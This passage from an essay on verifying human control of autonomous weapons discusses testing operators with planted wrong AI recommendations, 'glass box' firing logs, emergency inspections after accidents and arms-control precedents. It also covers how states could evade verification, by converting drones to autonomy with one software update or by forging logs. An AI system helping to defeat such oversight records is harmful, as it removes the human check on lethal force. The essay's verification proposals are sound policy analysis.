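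In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor over it or by just saying "Go". They would require one deliberate action to choose the target and another to fire, and the commander would have to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Records could confirm both actions, but not that the commander had thought about the target.

They could provide indirect evidence, however. An operator who approves 200 recommendations in a row at three seconds each is probably not judging any of them. A navy could also plant wrong recommendations and check whether operators reject them. If a careful operator would reject half of them, the chance of that operator approving ten in a row is about one in 1,000. The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar method. Participants have seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft,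 and then see a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst.

I think this is the best available test of whether human control is real, but it is mainly useful to the navy that runs it. A rival would have to trust that the navy hadn't warned its operators or picked its best ones for the test.

### Before the shooting or after it

Daley, writing about limits on training large AI models, warns that detecting a breach too late provides "information, not a warning". Glass boxes have this weakness. If a government secretly prepares a swarm to launch a surprise attack without human approval, the treaty organisation may not find out until several months into the war. By then the government will be more concerned about the war than about the treaty organisation's response.

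The glass box is better suited to accidents. If a malfunction causes a skirmish, both governments may want to know what happened, and they may have hours or days to decide whether to escalate. Evidence released in that time could still prevent a war, though it would come too late for the sailors involved. Altmann's delay of several months is much too long. The two sides would need an emergency procedure in which a few neutral engineers open ten minutes of the log within hours and report only whether a person ordered the shot.

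An honest government would have a reason to agree, though it might still refuse because the log would reveal how well its radar worked. The engineers also might not find out why the software fired, since that can take weeks. But they could quickly tell whether the log was the original, and the rival could compare the times and positions in the log with those the rival had recorded.

Physical limits do more to prevent a surprise attack, because a rival can see missiles leave a depot before anybody fires them. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining after-the-fact records with routine inspections and each country's own intelligence. They think this would reveal any violation large enough to be a serious threat. That seems too optimistic if a country already has thousands of legal, remotely controlled drones, because it could make them all autonomous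 with one software update.

Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Rivals today might similarly agree on distances and storage, which they can check, and leave out software.

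Engineers could begin testing glass boxes without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests starting with simulations and says researchers still need to systematically study how states might cheat. Two friendly navies could then try the boxes on unarmed boats while a separate team tries to forge the logs.
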